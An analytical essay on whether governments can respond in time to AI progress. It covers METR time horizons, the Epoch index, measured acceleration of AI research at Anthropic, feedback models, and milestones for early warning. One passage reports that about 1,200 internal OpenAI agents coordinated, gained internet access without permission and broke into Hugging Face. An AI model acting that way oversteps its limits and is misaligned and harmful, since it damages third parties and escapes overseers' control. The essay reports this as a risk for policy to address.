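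*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolations come from scores on Epoch's index, so the comparison doesn't directly test METR's measurements. METR also expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, and a gap of that size is compatible with the same doubling time. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which is more important for governments. If that continues, a law that takes a year will fall behind by fewer doublings. But four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

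### A single score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground than METR's tasks. Any one test soon becomes useless for comparing models, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

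> 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Models that never took the same test can then appear on one scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for earlier kinds of models. The change came with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons and in mathematics, but none on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

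Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, according to the chart published by Globaia. Epoch's trend up to June implied a record of about 168 by then, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the expected range. This may be the start of another acceleration, or Fable 5.2 may just be an unusually good model. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests, which can move older scores by a few points.

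The index has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. If so, a rise from 160 to 174 can't be compared in size with a rise from 130 to 144. The index can still show that one model is better than another and that the best score is rising faster than before, but not whether a model is twice as capable or has become dangerous in a particular way.

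### How a company makes a model

Researchers first test ideas in small experiments. The company then trains a large model, which can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Further training follows, and much of it now involves giving the model mathematics or programming problems and rewarding correct answers. Staff and sometimes outside groups test the model for useful abilities and dangers. The company starts using the model internally and later releases it, sometimes after more training and safety work.

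These stages overlap. A three-month training run is longer than the typical interval between releases, so a company can't wait until it has released one model to start training the next from scratch. It must work on several models at once, or release the same underlying model again after further training. Chan and colleagues mention this kind of repeated improvement as a way to progress without waiting for another long run. By the time a model is released, its successor is probably well advanced.

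A regulator could in principle act at any of these stages. A long training run uses a lot of computing power, which makes it easier to detect than further training of an existing model.

### What outsiders see, and when

Little is known about how many months the leading companies' internal systems are ahead of their public ones. Chan and colleagues describe companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and warn that AI could take over much of a company's research without anyone outside noticing.

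METR's records give a rough minimum for how long OpenAI had GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it logged a result for GPT-5 at about the time of the release. OpenAI must therefore have had a version ready for outside testing at least a week or two earlier, and internal use could have begun long before that.

Even outsiders with unusual access can publish only part of what they learn. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors would presumably learn from such details, but the redactions leave the public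 with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

Harm can also begin inside a company. In 2026, about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to complete separate cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rule that applied only when OpenAI released a model to customers would not have covered those tests.

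Independent measurement takes more time after a release. METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days, for GPT-5.4 after 36, for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 55, and for Gemini 3 Pro after 77. It published GPT-5.2's result on 4 February 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. METR has limited staff and skips some models. In mid-2026 it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

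Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and that METR publishes a result 55 days after the release. A regulator who waits for that result has a detection lag of almost four months. At the current pace, the length of task the best models can finish would have doubled in that time.

### Government delays in model time

The next table converts some of the durations from earlier sections into model time. It assumes that a company releases a model every 55 days, that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and that scores on Epoch's index rise 14 points a year. At these rates, the time horizon doubles every two releases by the same company.

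| Response | Days | Release intervals | Doublings of time horizon | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, attacks to signature | 45 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| China's generative AI measures, draft to duties | 126 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Waiting periods alone in a US agency rule | 186 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 7 |
| California SB 53, bill to duties | 359 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 14 |
| US agency rule, Cato's median | 401 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 15 |
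| New START, talks to first possible inspections | about 700 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 27 |
| US agency rule, Public Citizen's mean | about 880 | 16 | 8 | 34 |
| US agency rule, GAO's mean | about 1,460 | 27 | 13 | 56 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 1,564 | 28 | 14 | 60 |

Assuming the older seven-month doubling time would roughly halve the number of doublings, and assuming METR's 89-day doubling time would increase it by nearly a quarter.

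Converting legislative delay into growth in the length of tasks agents can finish is informative over a year or so. If agents can finish week-long tasks when a legislator introduces a bill like SB 53, they would be able to finish tasks of about ten weeks when its duties begin, and a careful drafter could plan for that.

By the same arithmetic, task length would reach about 200 years of one person's work after four years. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds anywhere near that far, and a task that long may not be meaningful. On Epoch's index, four years of progress amounts to 56 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2. An agency that takes four years to write a rule can't know what kind of system the rule will apply to.

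## What would automated AI research do to the comparison?

The conversions in the last table assume AI progress keeps its recent pace. Automating AI research could raise that pace, while a bill or a treaty would still take as many months as before. Companies already use AI for much of this research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

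These shares don't show how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Programming is only part of research, and a company can produce a lot of extra code that adds little.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

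The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, if a law takes 12 months to adopt and bring into force, Anthropic makes as much progress in that time as it previously made in about 23 months.

The result depends on the data and method used. METR's other analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. With a factor of 1.4, the 12-month law would miss about 17 months of progress at the old pace.

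METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, which gives it some reason to go easy on the company. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

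### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would be roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 rise from 1 to 1.9. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

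In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread the pseudonymous writer still adds to, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, in which case each company has sped up once and AI assistance need not explain either change.

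METR's evidence counts against part of this explanation. METR had data on how much computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training, so a sudden increase in the amount used for reasoning training should have been visible. But Anthropic could have learned to do that training better without using more computing power.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest line of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

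A jump in AI capabilities makes a government lose time once. With a steeper slope, AI advances further during each month of delay, and a feedback loop would make the slope keep getting steeper. METR's result is good evidence of a steeper slope at one company, but a year of data is too little to show that the slope will keep rising.

### Why researchers speed up more than progress does

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Models improve because researchers find better software and because companies use more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double.

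Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling software progress therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is about four to nine times, and she raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

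Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated a lower bound from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents alone have at least doubled researchers' output.

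Cotra's calculation starts from METR's doubling, so it can't confirm that AI caused it. But it shows why a company can automate most of its programming, and its staff can feel ten times as productive, while its models improve only twice as fast.

### What OpenAI's loss data add

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code.

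*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in five years at the old rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and then train several larger models in quick succession. The sudden fall would then come from clearing a backlog, not from AI making OpenAI's research seven times faster, and the pace should drop once the backlog is gone.

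OpenAI's record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the factor of seven compares the recent pace with an unusually slow period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

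Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and stresses the same limitation.

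The capability indices don't show as sharp a break as the loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, but presented this only as a hypothesis. For now, the loss data are better evidence that pretraining has started to improve again than that AI is driving the improvement.

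### A model of the feedback

The measurements so far concern partial automation. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to work out what could happen if AI systems did all of the research:

> dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is software quality, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. When *A* doubles, the company can train an equally capable model with half the computation. *dA/dt* is the rate at which software improves over time, *t*. *E* is the effective amount of research labour, whether human or AI. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

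Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

> growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If the workforce stays the same size and β is 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. Human research therefore needs a growing workforce to maintain its pace.

Full automation changes this because better software also enlarges the workforce. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. *E* is then proportional to *A*, or *E = kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

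> growth rate = c × A^(λ−β),

where *c* stands for the constant k^λ. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and the next improvement comes sooner. If λ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce can grow, and progress slows down.

Economists express this comparison as the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady rate when r equals 1, and slows when r is below 1.

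Software can also improve by making each automated researcher more capable, not just cheaper to run. Nobody knows how many mediocre researchers equal one brilliant one, but Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in the same proportion in that case, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

### How many doublings fit into a delay

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

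For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. The time needed for *n* doublings is

> 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^n) / (1 − 0.76) months.

After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, software improves more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

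To apply this to governments, one can turn the formula round and ask how many doublings occur during a response lag of *L* months:

> n = ln(1 − 0.24 × L / 4.5) / ln(0.76)

For a lag of 12 months, the expression in brackets is 0.36, which gives 3.7 doublings. The next table compares this with a constant pace and with a case where r is about 0.69, in which each doubling takes 24% longer than the last.

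| Response lag | Constant pace | Accelerating (r ≈ 1.39) | Slowing (r ≈ 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 doublings | 1.4 doublings | 1.3 doublings |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 18 months | 4.0 | 11.7 | 3.1 |

These are doublings of software quality, so they can't be converted directly into the time horizons or index points of the previous section. The count starts on the day of full automation, which no company has reached. If a government starts drafting a year earlier, less of its response time falls after that day.

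The three cases are almost identical after six months, so an official with only that much data could hardly tell an intelligence explosion from steady progress, or even from a slowdown. By 18 months, software is 16 times better at a constant pace and more than 3,000 times better in the accelerating case.

If progress accelerates, the benefit of responding a month sooner therefore depends on how long the response would otherwise take. At a constant pace, any six-month cut in response time avoids 1.3 doublings. In the accelerating case, cutting a response from 18 months to 12 avoids eight doublings, while cutting it from 12 months to 6 avoids 2.3.

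Acceleration also shortens warning time. Suppose a safeguard must be in force before software quality has risen 16-fold. At a constant pace, the government has 18 months from full automation. In the accelerating case, it has 12.5 months, barely more than California needed to pass SB 53 and bring it into force. An agency rule that took Cato's median of 401 days would miss the deadline by about three weeks.

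The equation can't describe delays much longer than 18 months. The doublings get shorter so quickly that together they never take more than about 19 months, which would mean infinite progress in a finite time. Physical limits rule this out, so the equation must fail before then. The 18-month result is also sensitive to rounding, since using 76.3% instead of 76% lowers it from 11.7 doublings to 10.9. The EU AI Act took twice as long as the 19-month limit to go from proposal to signature.

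### When research has diminishing returns

The slowing case in the table reflects the possibility that some of the progress the equation credits to labour came from computing power, since companies gained both at the same time. This matters because an intelligence explosion driven by software would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips. If computing power accounts for half the progress, as Cotra's simple calculation assumes, λ falls from 1.40 to 0.70. With β still at 1.01, r is about 0.69 and the feedback loop dies away.

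Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r are too uncertain to establish whether it is above 1. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1 (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71). The third is 1.07 to 3.21.

Other errors could push r in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have been very important for recent models. Researchers also measure labour indirectly, for example by counting people who publish papers, which could bias r either way. Economists have tested such equations mainly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so the equations may not hold at far higher rates.

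Low returns would not necessarily leave governments more time. Full automation could still produce a large initial jump, because the automated workforce would be far larger than the thousands of researchers frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

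The accelerating case leaves out this jump, since it starts at today's pace. Suppose that automation immediately tripled the pace, but r was only 0.69. Software quality would double about five times in the first year, compared with 3.7 times in the accelerating case. A legislature that needed 12 months to act would therefore be further behind than in the accelerating case, despite the lower returns.

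### What could hold research back

Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) examines whether computing power would limit automated research. Even a million automated researchers couldn't test all their ideas if each test needed a large share of the company's chips. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

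More efficient software would not remove this bottleneck. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more capable frontier model with the same chips, so realistic experiments have to grow too. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some improvements work well only at large scale, and small experiments would miss them.

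Training time could matter sooner. In the accelerating case, the third doubling begins after about eight months and takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run. If no doubling could take less than three months, software quality would double 3.4 times in 12 months and 5.4 times in 18, instead of 3.7 and 11.7. This limit would prevent most of the explosive growth by month 18 but would make little difference to a government that responds within a year.

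Companies can partly avoid the limit by training existing models further or by making training more efficient, so that it takes less time to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either method can go.

Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training models on problems with checkable answers can make up for some of the shortfall. AI research suits this kind of training because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether performance improves, whereas in biology the result may depend on a slow laboratory experiment.

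Tasks that AI can't do would also limit the acceleration. If a tenth of the work must stay at human speed, the whole process can't run more than about ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time. Staff freed from the other work could help with the remaining tenth, so the limit isn't quite fixed. Still, the tenfold acceleration in the feedback calculation requires AI to take over nearly everything, including tasks that it currently fails. GPT-6, for example, can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff solve in hours or days.

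Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause explosive AI progress, despite bottlenecks from tasks that resist automation. Nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow the rest.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is some evidence against an early limit, although the details are redacted. It is little evidence about whether a limit would appear at five or ten times the old pace, because no company has reached such speeds. For policy, the first year after full automation is the most useful part of the calculation. The bottlenecks change the first-year result much less than they change the 18-month figure, and an initial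 jump would make the first-year result worse.

### Does slow adoption leave more time?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will change society gradually, over decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing useful products, and getting those products adopted across the economy. People and organisations have to change how they work before a technology has large effects, and this happens at human speed. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and production around electric motors, which took decades.

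On this view, counting doublings in a laboratory exaggerates the problem for governments. A hospital will not replace its procedures every time a model improves, and safety rules and liability make adoption slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Legislators could watch the early uses of AI and regulate the harmful ones before they became common. Chan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because scientists would still have to run experiments and manufacturers build supply chains.

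Automating AI research does not depend on wide adoption, because one company can automate its own research without persuading hospitals or banks to change. AI research is also well suited to automation because it is mostly digital, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than other industries'. AI's share of Anthropic's research and development rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Companies use new systems internally first, so those systems can immediately help build their successors.

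Slow adoption therefore gives governments more time for some rules than for others. A rule on AI in medical diagnosis has to apply before hospitals rely on it, which may take them years to do. But rules on securing a model against theft, or on supervising the agents that do a company's research, have to apply while the model is still inside the company. OpenAI's agents were still inside the company when they broke into Hugging Face.

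Slow adoption can also make a danger worse, because defences have to spread too. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. In computer security, AI might find and repair flaws as fast as it exploits them, but an organisation that takes weeks to approve each repair would remain exposed.

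## Can any observable milestone warn early enough?

Full automation of AI research could leave governments with little time to respond, so officials would want a warning before it happens. Three kinds of milestone could provide one. A *capability* milestone is a level of performance in tests, such as finishing a week-long programming task. A *deployment* milestone is a level of use, such as AI doing half of a company's research. An *effect* milestone is a measured speed of progress, such as models improving twice as fast as before.

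A model must be able to do research before a company can hand research over to it, and progress speeds up only after that, so the milestones should arrive roughly in that order. Capability milestones therefore give governments the most time to respond, but they are also the weakest evidence that an acceleration will follow. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so nobody can calculate how often any of these milestones would be a false alarm.

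### Capability: what models can do in tests

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. It treats benchmarks as leading indicators, because models acquire an ability before companies adopt it. It sorts the tasks of AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting research strategy. Several benchmarks covered the lowest level and a few covered the second, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for the top two.

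Full automation requires all four, so the most relevant test results may arrive only shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly models move from one rung to the next. Evaluators have since begun to test the higher rungs. METR, for example, now uses a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

A developer can test a model as soon as it has a working version. Outside evaluators get access later and only briefly. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The public waits even longer. METR (2026) recorded its observations about the next version, Mythos 5.2, on 23 September and published them 47 days later, after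 Anthropic had reviewed and edited the text.

Test results can exaggerate how useful a model is. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR also found that an AI agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved greatly since then, but most benchmarks still consist of well-defined tasks with checkable answers.

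The opposite mistake is also possible. Toner and colleagues mention that models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which some observers took as a sign of limited intelligence. Others blamed the software connecting the models to the computer. If the software was the problem, improving it would produce a sudden gain that earlier test results gave no reason to expect.

Capability milestones still leave more time than the alternatives. Suppose a company can automate most of its research once agents can finish projects that take a person three months. Agents can now finish tasks that take about one working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach three months, or 13 weeks, after 3.7 doublings, which take about 13 months. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will automate months-long research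 projects by mid-2028, about a year and a half from now. Full automation could come later than either date, because it may also require agents to handle vague instructions and learn on the job.

### Deployment: how much of the work AI does

A company can see every day how much of its work it gives to AI, but outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had written over 80% of its code in May. In September, it reported that 26% of its research in August was done with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Each figure became public within about a month, but Anthropic could have withheld both.

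The choice of measure greatly affects when a rule takes effect. A rule based on code would have taken effect by May, when AI's share of largely unsupervised research was probably still far below 26%. Google has reported that AI generates half of its new code, but officials can't use these figures to rank the two companies because new code is not the same as approved code.

Measures of volume also overstate the benefit. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the number of lines and not their quality. A company could reach any target for AI-written code by having its models write more of it.

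In Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the researchers propose at least 14 metrics because no single one tracks automation reliably. Several concern deployment:

- how researchers spend their time
- how many researchers the company employs
- how it divides its computing power between uses
- what share of research spending goes on capital
- what AI systems have permission to do
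- how much the company uses AI for high-stakes decisions

Some of these signs would change late. Toner and colleagues warn that a company could sideline its researchers well before it hires fewer of them. Spending and computing power are probably better early signs, because a company has to pay for AI work as it happens.

Even an accurate measure of AI's share of research is a poor guide to how much time is left, because three extrapolations give dates spread over almost a year. If AI's share of Anthropic's research keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 90% in September 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest in the middle and slowing near 100%, the same two figures imply January 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a third extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of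 that year.

All three extrapolations could also be wrong in the same way if people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, a scenario Toner and colleagues describe as an "expanding pie". AI might then do 90% of what researchers did in 2025 while people remain essential. A regulator could check for this by asking what researchers now spend their time on, which is one reason to collect several metrics together.

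### Effect: how fast models improve

Measured speed is the closest of the three to what governments want to know, but it is also the slowest to appear. If the best score on Epoch's index began to rise by 28 points a year instead of 14, it would gain about 1.2 extra points a month. Individual models vary so much that in November 2026 a score six points above the trend would still have been within Epoch's 90% range. A doubled pace would take about five months to produce a lead that large.

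Relying on public data can lengthen the delay because a company's newest models haven't been released yet. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September 2026. A card for another model put it at about 1.7, and the estimate reached 1.9 once METR included more unreleased models. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal scores could have seen the higher figure sooner.

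A faster pace may also have causes other than automation by AI. A rule based only on speed would have wrongly treated OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, which came with reasoning models, as a sign of automation.

### The case of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. Either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace.

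The second route also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that a continuation of the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic measures the doubling against the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it.

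| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's scores begin to rise about twice as fast, by METR's later estimate |
| 8 May 2026 | METR criticises the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report |
| 15 July 2026 | METR later considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by this date |
| August 2026 | Anthropic tells the public that AI has sped up its research by less than a factor of 2 |
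| 12 August to 29 October 2026 | METR staff work inside Anthropic |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its assessment |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold |

METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

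The August report had a different problem. "Less than a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the threshold was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

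Testing one model at a time also obscured the change. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends". This was reassuring only if the trend itself was safe, and METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day it said that the company had met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

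The people with the most information disagreed too. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, read METR's findings on 6 November as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic based its decision of 10 November on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current ones. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

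### How long was the detection lag?

About 13 months passed between the start of the faster progress and METR's publication. METR's team began work about ten months in. The study took 11 weeks, and METR published it a week later. Some of the initial wait was unavoidable, because detecting a change of pace takes several months of data. If the earlier estimate of five months is about right, METR could have begun roughly five months sooner.

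The lag is shorter, at 113 days, if it runs from 15 July, when Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, to 5 November. The length of task that agents can finish doubles in about that time at the current pace. An official who read the private risk report in August would have learned of the 1.97 figure two to three months before the public did.

In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If a company with all its own data can miss an acceleration, outsiders should expect to take longer to notice one.

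The detection also had few immediate consequences. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy includes plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

### How much time would a doubled pace leave?

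In the feedback model, a company that has fully automated its research doubles its pace of progress after about 9.5 months and reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17. If a safeguard must be in force before the tenfold point, and officials act when the pace doubles, they have roughly 7.5 months, minus the time it takes to detect the doubling.

| How officials learn that the pace has doubled | Detection lag | Time left before tenfold |
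|---|---|---|
| The company reports it within two weeks | 0.5 months | 7 months |
| A public study, as fast as from 15 July to 5 November 2026 | 3.7 months | 3.8 months |
| They wait for a full year of doubled progress | 5.8 months | Less than 2 months |
| A public study, as slow as from October 2025 to November 2026 | About 13 months | None, 5.5 months too late |

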